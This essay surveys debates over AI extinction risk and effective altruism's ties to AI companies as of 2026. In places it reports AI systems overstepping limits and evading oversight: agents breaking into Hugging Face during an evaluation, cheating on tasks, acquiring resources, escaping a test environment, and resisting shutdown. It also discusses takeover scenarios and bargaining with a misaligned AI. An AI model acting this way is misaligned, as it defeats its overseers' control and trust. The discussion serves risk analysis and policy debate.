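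Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

### What the forecasters got right and wrong

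The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, the first with known answers. Four were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and both groups underestimated progress on all four.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
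|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average of the four | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups overestimated progress in some technologies, so they were not simply too cautious. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to be capturing far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they were. The experts were further off on both. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and clearly more accurate than members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would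 continue.

The experts' better record on AI is some reason to trust them more than the superforecasters on how fast it will improve. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, against the experts' 9%, and the timeline forecasts of late 2026 make 1% look much too low. The record is weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is. The sceptics in the follow-up already expected very capable AI this century, so faster progress undermines their view that AI will take centuries to displace people, but not their view that killing everyone would be hard.

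The participants who made the most accurate short-term forecasts were not consistently more or less worried about long-term risk than the rest, so the results so far give no good way to choose between the groups' extinction estimates. More questions will have answers in 2030.

### Should governments use these numbers?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable ...*, argue that governments should not base policy on these figures. They don't object to estimating the risk as an academic exercise. Their concern is that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and they see three ways a forecaster might provide one:

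- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. There is no comparable record for superintelligent AI, and the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution are too different to supply a number.
- **A reliable theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from very large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has a model like that for how people will develop and govern AI.
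- **A good track record.** Someone who predicts elections well has not shown any skill at predicting extinction, and ordinary scoring can't detect forecasters who greatly exaggerate very rare events.

They support the last point with a calculation. In it, one forecaster always states the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. With a common scoring method, their scores differ by an average of around 0.01², or one in 10,000. Luck would hide a difference that small until each had made something like 100 million forecasts. Yet the second forecaster would say 1% for a danger whose true probability was one in a million.

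Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one, and should reject restrictions on AI development. Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a policy that has to be useful if the risk is negligible should also have to be useful if it is high. Forecasters add that words like "negligible" are also estimates, only vaguer ones. A government that leaves AI alone has implicitly judged the risk low enough to accept.

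How much precision a decision needs depends on its cost. A policy breaks even when

risk = cost ÷ (value at stake × share of the risk that the policy removes)

At the $2 million per life used earlier for governments, the lives of the 8.2 billion people alive today are worth $16.4 quadrillion. If a research programme cost $10 billion and removed 1% of the risk of extinction, it would break even at a risk of about 0.006%, so it would be worth funding at either the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%. If a long pause in AI development cost the world $50 trillion, including the benefits it delayed, and removed a quarter of the risk, it would break even at about 1.2%, so it would be worthwhile only at the experts' estimate. At the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million, neither policy would be worth its cost.

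Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against burdensome restrictions, because whether they are justified depends on which group is right. It is much weaker against minor precautions, which even a fairly sceptical estimate can justify. Some of the follow-up's sceptics reached a similar view without any arithmetic. One wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should get the same response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

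A probability of catastrophe is also not enough to choose a policy. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance that it kills everyone is close to zero only because people would deflect it, so the low risk is not a reason to cancel the deflection. Someone who gives a low figure for AI may likewise be counting on safety work that has not happened yet. A government needs to know how much difference its own policy would make, and the 1% and the quarter in the calculations above are guesses with even less evidence behind them than the risk estimates.

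## What do people who agree on the danger disagree about?

In a February 2026 survey, the median attendee at the Summit on Existential Security put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment this century at 25%, but attendees wanted quite different things done about it. The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into each of several problems than they do now, and scored the answers from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

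AI-enabled human takeover scored highest, with a mean of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. "Better futures", or improving the futures in which humanity survives, scored +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, which MIRI was already warning about twenty years ago, scored −0.14.

The low score for misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expect AGI after 2032. Those who expect it by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment. The survey doesn't explain the split, but one plausible reason is that someone who expects AGI in 2030 thinks there are four years left to solve misalignment. Someone who expects it in 2038 may assume that the companies will have done much of the research by then, and that hardly anyone will have worked on coups. The opposite split would also have made sense, since slow research has more time to produce results if AGI is far away.

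Respondents could also name up to three of 14 fields that should get significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three fields at random, each would have got about 21%. A respondent could consider technical research the most valuable work in the field and still leave it out because AI companies already pay for a lot of it. One respondent chose fields that would prepare society to respond strongly to a "shot across the bow", meaning a crisis short of catastrophe.

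The critic who called the Summit's guests "heavily selected" also found the question about resources confusing. Some people may have imagined the whole field growing and answered "more" for everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget. Suppose misaligned AI gets $60 million of a $100 million budget, and two people both think its share should be 50%. The one who imagines the budget growing to $150 million wants $75 million for misaligned AI and answers "more", while the one who imagines a fixed budget wants $50 million and answers "less". The score of −0.14 is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The order of the scores is more reliable, because on either reading people would tend to give higher scores to the problems they want to favour.

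### Technical research, and letting AI do it

The case for technical alignment work is that the other plans eventually depend on it. A treaty might hold back superintelligence for ten years, but if people ever want to build it, someone has to know how to make it act on human intentions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prominently argues that researchers can make a lot of progress on reducing alignment risks soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pausing AI made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying those models for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he believes one or two extra years of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

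AI companies also plan to have AI do much of the research. In the simplest version, people start with a system about as capable as a good researcher and align it well enough to trust its work. They then run many copies of it to work out how to align a more capable successor, which helps align the next one. In memos written for the Summit, some people treated this plan as a real strategy, while others asked how it differs from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

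One difficulty is that AI speeds up other research too. Suppose dangerous systems are three years of ordinary research away and a good alignment method is six. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the dangerous systems arrive in 3.6 months and the method in 7.2, which is too late. The plan works only if AI speeds up alignment research at least twice as much as it speeds up other research, or if companies hold the other research back.

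People also have to check the results, and no automatic test can show whether a new training method will keep a superintelligence honest. If the system doing the research is misaligned, its mistakes may be deliberate and hard to find.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, objects in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that the AI companies' plans amount to letting AI systems take charge and hoping they do it well. He admits that, except for not building superintelligence at all, the alternatives he has seen are worse or would fall apart.

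MacAskill suggests a way to lower the risk even if alignment partly fails. In his interview with Wiblin, he proposes training AI systems to be cautious about resources, as people are, and then paying them to cooperate. Take an AI with a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth about $1 quadrillion. If it values every dollar equally, it won't give up that chance for less than $500 trillion. If its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth instead, and a failed attempt would leave it with $1 million, it would settle for about $32 billion:

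√($1 quadrillion × $1 million) ≈ $32 billion

An AI might not believe the offer, since it can't sue anyone who breaks the agreement and the situation might be a test. MacAskill thinks people can largely solve both problems. But researchers would still have to train the AI to be cautious, and if they can't reliably make it honest, they may not be able to make it cautious either.

### Regulation and government capacity

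Supporters of regulation argue that a company that slows down for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, so good intentions are unlikely to last unless the same rules apply to every company.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would make companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, even if the company only meant to use it internally. Rules that covered only customers' use of AI would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, because those agents were taking part in an evaluation.

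In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to AI companies policing themselves. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to go public. This is a good reason to keep Amodei from writing the law, but a weak reason to reject its measures.

Governments may also be too slow to enforce such a law. In an 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill predicts that companies will adopt AI much faster than governments, which have to worry about data privacy, procurement rules and whether a machine's decisions are legitimate. An agency working at human speed would then supervise companies that do most of their work with AI.

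Eli Lifland, the "AI 2027" co-author, supports the testing, the evaluators and the power to block models. He expects bitter disputes over individual decisions, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. His main objection is that a domestic law can't provide enough time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that.

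### An international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want to stop the development of superintelligence altogether. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues restate the argument that Karnofsky examined in 2012, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, with lethal results. They also argue that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

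They conclude that human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. If they are right, a company can't fix the problem by being more careful than its rivals. Soares thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

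Under one form of treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap how much computation anyone could use to train an AI system. Because the two countries don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. Governments would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer, but people could keep using today's AI. PauseAI campaigns for a halt like this. One Summit respondent wanted the survey to list a pause separately so that they could answer "much more". They accepted that a pause would be very hard to achieve, but thought every plan for going ahead at full speed looked fragile.

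Amodei describes a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that people can build it safely. His disagreement with MIRI is mostly about safety. MIRI could accept his other two reasons and still want a halt, since building powerful AI first is no advantage if it kills everyone.

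People who want a halt also disagree about how to get one. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause, criticised campaigners who mainly tell companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He added that the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look.

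Geoffrey Irving, who leads the alignment organisation Resolution, defends a more limited version. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one company stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. Alexander's side would rather have companies promise to pause if others do. Irving doubts that this is easier, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

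### Coups and a world with AGI

Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, studies what could go wrong even if alignment succeeds. MacAskill asks people to imagine a century of technological progress in ten years while human thinking stays at its normal speed. If the century from 1925 to 2025 had taken ten years, the atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted a little over a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, said its leaders would probably have taken much riskier actions if they had had only a day to decide.

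MacAskill agrees that leaving such problems to a later, aligned superintelligence would work in many cases, but not in all. If a leader has already used AI to seize permanent power, for example, it is too late to ask an AI for a better constitution.

Preventing AI-enabled coups can conflict with other safety plans. Some people who worry about extinction want very few organisations, or even only one, to be able to build dangerous AI, because each extra builder adds to the risk of disaster. MacAskill wants power spread widely, because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong values and that the people who reach the top are often worse than average.

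Wiblin asked MacAskill about this conflict. Forethought had published a design for an international project to build superintelligence, led mainly by democracies, and some readers thought it was a perfect way to set up a power grab. MacAskill accepted that there was "a huge tension", but argued that the likely alternative is a project run by the United States alone. Any one democracy might become authoritarian during the transition, but five are unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent 20% chance, the chance of all five becoming authoritarian would be about 1 in 3,000. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, though, because every leader would face the same temptation from the technology at once.

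The strongest objection to Forethought's agenda is that it achieves little if misaligned AI takes over first. Someone who puts that risk at 90% should probably work on alignment or a halt. But someone who puts it at 25% thinks humanity will most likely keep control of AI, in which case it matters a great deal who has power and what they do with it.

### Which beliefs decide between the plans

Joseph Carlsmith, whose six-step risk estimate appeared earlier, now works at Anthropic. Writing for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) names three things that make advanced AI safer to develop: progress on safety methods, the ability to measure how dangerous a system is, and the ability to hold development back. Amodei expects a lot from safety methods, so he thinks modest restraint is enough, while MIRI expects very little from them and relies almost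 entirely on restraint.

Evidence from current models has not settled how hard alignment is. Some of the Summit's memos said that researchers had already reduced many of the worrying signs in models trained by reinforcement learning. Others said that current models are meaningfully misaligned, and that the same flaws in a far more capable system would threaten everyone.

Both camps have the same facts about the Hugging Face attack. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and get onto the internet. Amodei is alarmed too, and fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the whole internet. He concludes that companies should slow down and study such failures. A pessimist can answer that these agents were caught because they weren't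 yet good enough at hiding, and that fixing the visible failures may leave the hidden ones in place.

Expecting AGI soon makes a halt more urgent but leaves less time to negotiate one. In a November 2026 post, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance that AI misalignment would end normal life within a year at perhaps 20%, through deaths, enslavement or side effects such as a major war. On that estimate, a treaty that takes five years could come too late. Wennerberg (2026) quotes the post in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* and complains that dry qualifications buried the warning.

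Two people with the same estimate of the risk can choose different plans. Suppose Ruth and Omar both put the risk of extinction from AI at 25%, and each has enough money for one campaign. Each can call for a two-year slowdown, during which companies work on alignment, or for a long international halt.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if nothing changes | 25% | 25% |
| Risk after a two-year slowdown | 10% | 23% |
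| Chance that the campaign wins a slowdown | 40% | 40% |
| **Expected cut in risk from the slowdown campaign** | **6 points** | **0.8 points** |
| Risk after a long halt | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the campaign wins a halt | 2% | 20% |
| **Expected cut in risk from the halt campaign** | **0.4 points** | **4 points** |

The expected cut in risk from each option is the amount it would lower risk if it won, multiplied by its chance of winning. By this measure, Ruth should pay for the slowdown and Omar should pay for the halt.

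Ruth would be hard to persuade with arguments about diplomacy, because she would prefer a halt only if its chance of success were above 30%. Omar would change his mind if he thought that chance was below 4%, or if he agreed with Ruth about what researchers could achieve in two years. More debate about whether the risk is 25% or 30% would probably not change either person's position.

In practice the plans overlap more than this. Lifland wants to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

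### The pacing proposals of 2026

Until 2026, most calls to slow AI down came from outside the leading companies. That July, employees of those companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It now has 1,386 signatures. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many people in the companies want a slowdown, but no company thinks it can risk slowing down alone.

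On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

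OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. For each word, or piece of a word, the model gives a probability to everything that might come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came i-th, then over N words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that no company could get below. "Pretraining loss" is the logarithm of perplexity.

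Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes them capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

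In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, scores on a general index of ability rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as for the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve their models.

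OpenAI's proposal also leaves out the hardest parts of an agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check on the companies, or what would happen to one that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

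The criticism of the text is fair, but OpenAI has given something up for its position. It says it paused training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also credits it with publishing perplexity figures useful to competitors.

Amodei prefers waiting periods of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve its future models. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version and has delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland and his colleagues used their forecasting model to estimate how much extra time each measure would provide. They assumed that companies would apply the waiting periods throughout the acceleration, and their figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

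| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

They estimate that the six-week delay to pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The measures he now proposes would provide a few months of that time, and those Anthropic has adopted would provide a few weeks.

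### Critics who reject the focus on extinction

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI ethics, argues that effective altruism drives AI research and has created a race to spread harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety'". The technology critic Paris Marx calls the AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products sound powerful and distracts from everyday harms.

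Many people outside AI safety share this attitude. Wennerberg describes asking at one of Marx's book talks why people who fear extinction have so little to do with people who protest against data centres, and says the audience laughed.

Gebru's charge about a race has some merit, and Amodei concedes part of it. He writes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the field. Her charge is an objection to building the systems, though, and Yudkowsky and Soares make it too. They and Gebru could campaign against the same company for different reasons.

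The idea that extinction warnings are advertising fits some company executives better than it fits MIRI, which has no AI product to sell. Gioino reports that Soares hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade, which suggests he believes his own warnings. Wennerberg, who takes no position on whether the predictions are true, also assumes that safety researchers mean what they say.

Even sincere concern about extinction could crowd out attention to other harms. Some measures would address both. An evaluator with an employee's access could look for discrimination as well as for signs that a model is deceiving its makers, and public reports of serious incidents would help anyone an AI system had hurt. But a cap on perplexity doesn't help someone a biased system has already turned down for a job, and a legislature that takes months to negotiate one has less time to deal with biased systems.

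## Should effective altruists work for and be funded by AI companies?

Critics distrust the movement's warnings partly because effective altruists helped fund, found and staff the companies they warn about. These ties began almost ten years ago, when the sums were small by today's standards.

### From a $30 million grant to a $1.5 trillion company

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI already had pledges of about $1 billion from other donors and hardly needed the money. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted a say in how the laboratory handled safety, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher who also advised Open Philanthropy.

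The Amodeis and five colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021, and much of its early money came from people close to effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, of $580 million, in April 2022. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt seven months later, and its administrators sold the Anthropic shares to repay creditors.

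People as well as money have moved between effective altruism and AI companies. Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, and left the following spring. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he said he was no longer much involved in grantmaking. He now works on strategy at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, lists these connections and adds that Amanda Askell, who leads the team shaping the personality of Anthropic's Claude models, was once married to William MacAskill.

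### What Anthropic and its founders have pledged

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has promised 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. At that valuation, the company's pledge is worth $75 billion, and the founders' pledge is worth $12 billion for every 1% of Anthropic they collectively own.

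The $75 billion alone is sixty times Compact's $1.25 billion estimate of effective altruist grants in 2025, but charities don't have it yet. KQED describes non-profits preparing to grow in the hope of a windfall. Founders and staff usually have to wait some months after a company goes public before they can sell their shares, and the price may fall before then. A donor can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, get an immediate tax deduction, and then take years to choose a charity.

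Nobody knows how much will reach AI safety, since hospitals and universities are charities too. Suppose the company's 5% keeps its value and goes out evenly over ten years:

| Share that goes to AI safety | AI safety funding per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | $75 million |
| 10% | $750 million |
| 30% | $2.25 billion |

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, so the pledge could be anything between a minor addition to the field's funding and its largest source. The founders' shares would add to that. The field would also have the problem of finding enough people who can spend the money well.

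In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) is confident that "billions and billions of dollars" will flow to effective altruism, describing Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei as one of the first effective altruists. Scribner reports that Amodei has never identified as one. Still, he took an early interest in the movement's central question. Jared Kaplan recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they spent part of a car journey discussing investigating which charitable causes could do the most good. Founders with that interest may well give to the movement's causes even if they don't call themselves effective altruists.

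### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

When Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, he published his reasons and his doubts. His main reason was that working there, especially helping to design Claude's character, might be the best way he could help the transition to advanced AI go well. He also thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, mainly because companies with the most capable models can do things that outsiders can't, or can't do as well. They can run alignment experiments on those models and publish the results, show the public when a model behaves alarmingly, and set standards that other companies copy. Eventually, they could also use their AI systems to do safety research. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do such things, but he was wary of any plan that relied on it doing them even if they would cripple its business.

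His own job was to help write the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. He acknowledged a good argument that this matters little for preventing an AI takeover, since anyone can write "do not take over the world" and the hard part is building a system that obeys. He took the job partly because a model might follow its instructions and still do something catastrophic, and partly because the document also affects other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also wanted to see firsthand how companies make the decisions he had been writing about.

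Carlsmith then answered the usual objections. The most basic is that nobody should help Anthropic because it makes the world more dangerous by intensifying the race. When he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic, he felt worse about the industry, but he admitted that a fair comparison would have to include what the company's staff would do instead. He was "less sure than I'd like to be" that the company does more good than harm. Even if it does harm overall, he thought some people there do good. Someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, by default, to strengthen what it already does, but a particular job can have the opposite effect.

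Others argue that safety-minded people should campaign from outside to hold back AI development. Carlsmith supports holding it back, but replied that the time gained is useful only if somebody learns to make the systems safe. He had no real answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and said he was "mostly just biting the bullet".

He also wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important role in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. One reader called the post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" that reached the opposite conclusion, and wanted him to lobby for a treaty instead. Another replied that he simply weighed the objections and answers differently.

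I find the case for Carlsmith's job at Anthropic reasonable, because somebody will write Claude's instructions and he had spent years studying how such systems go wrong. That case doesn't extend to everyone at the company. An engineer who makes training more efficient has no comparable justification unless Anthropic as a whole does more good than harm, which is the claim Carlsmith was least sure of.

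### What critics fear

The charge of speeding up the race has some basis in Anthropic's history. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic's researchers helped accelerate AI, including through Dario Amodei's work on the early GPT models at OpenAI. There is also some evidence that early investors believed Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier by building models more capable than anyone else's, which it now does. Carlsmith thinks the original reluctance was real, since the company took costly steps to hold back, and he distinguishes abandoning an intention from breaking a promise. If Anthropic did make a promise, he thinks breaking it is a reason to trust its other promises less.

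Safety researchers may also lend a company credibility it hasn't earned. A politician who hears that many of the most worried people in the field work at Anthropic may conclude that it has the danger under control. Carlsmith tried to prevent this by publishing his disagreements, but far more people will notice where he works than will read them.

OpenAI's history is the best test so far of whether influence from inside a company survives a conflict. Karnofsky left its board in 2021, after the grant had ended. Two other directors also had ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of Effective Ventures. In November 2023 they and two colleagues dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, when many were about to sell shares at a valuation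 of $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not enforce the decision once staff and investors opposed it. The dispute was about candour, and the board explained itself badly, so a clearer case might have ended differently. But a board that tried to stop a profitable company from training its next model would face the same pressure.

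Anthropic has a trust meant to protect its mission. A reader of Carlsmith's post understood that by November 2024 the trust controlled three of the five board seats, but that a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the arrangement. Anthropic's stock market flotation brings in many shareholders with no special interest in safety. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the AI race, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so if necessary.

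Critics inside the movement are harsher. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, an EA Forum writer regrets trying to persuade people on the AI industry's "money and glory payroll" and gives up on them. A reader who had donated $30,000 to PauseAI objected to being dismissed along with the companies' employees. Another reader cited a survey in which only 5% of the Forum's users wanted to accelerate AI.

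Williams, who published on the day Anthropic went public, argues that the movement is too close to the industry to restrain it. Three weeks earlier, Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, had accused effective altruists of almost the opposite, a premeditated campaign to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Both can be partly right, since campaigners and company employees are mostly different people. But if Wang is right about the campaign, the movement's ties to the industry have not stopped it from opposing the industry's most obvious commercial interest.

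### Hendrycks on utilitarians in AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, worries less about how money affects effective altruists than about the utilitarianism some of them hold. Utilitarians believe the best action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, whoever experiences it. If AI systems can be happy, and the universe could hold vastly more of them than of humans, a utilitarian might prefer a future full of happy machines even if pursuing it put human survival at risk.

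Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction, but he worries about a forced choice. If voters decided to keep humans in charge of everything, employees who believe that AI systems would govern better might see the vote as locking in a terrible mistake, and release a system able to take control. Hendrycks calls this an "insider threat" and wants the government to block the influence of such people once companies depend less on individual researchers.

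As evidence, Hendrycks cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior. He also quotes a philosopher who wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson of Forethought, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI one. Critch's figure is one person's guess about the whole industry, so it is weak evidence about effective altruists. Davidson, as Hendrycks points out, was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human, and many people who love democracy might hesitate between the two.

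In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an EA Forum discussion of the essay, one reader found it odd to portray a movement "almost obsessively" concerned with extinction as relaxed about it. A utilitarian can have good reasons to keep humans in control, since AI systems might feel nothing or might suffer. Another reader argued that even someone who wants machines to inherit the universe needs alignment first, because a misaligned system would pursue some arbitrary goal rather than anyone's wellbeing. A third answered that a misaligned system could still be very good at making itself happy.

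Readers also attacked Hendrycks's alternative, "Eigenism", which weights concern for others by how closely connected they are to you. One said the Eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from a different culture combined.

The list of marriages and shared houses shows who knows whom, but very little about who would risk human extinction. Carlsmith moved from the movement's largest funder to work on Claude's character, but he wants nobody to build superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. Hendrycks has an outside tie too, since he has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI. His claim that a small group should not decide humanity's future on its own holds up without the evidence about utilitarians, and Carlsmith makes much the same claim about companies.

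### What would a conflict of interest look like?

Even an honest person has a conflict of interest when others rely on their judgement and they stand to gain from judging one way. On LessWrong, a reader asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to train further or release. If such a finding lowered the share price by 5%, someone with $4 million in shares would lose $200,000. Carlsmith had said he would arrange his life so that he could afford to leave, or to see the shares lose value, but recognised that some risk remained.

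Giving the shares away only partly solves this problem. A founder who has pledged 80% has less personal reason to protect the share price, but the charities now have a reason to protect it. A 1% fall in Anthropic's shares takes $750 million off the value of the company's own pledge. At $5,500 per life saved by bednets, that money could in theory save about 136,000 lives. Even an entirely selfless effective altruist could decide to keep quiet about a safety problem for that reason.

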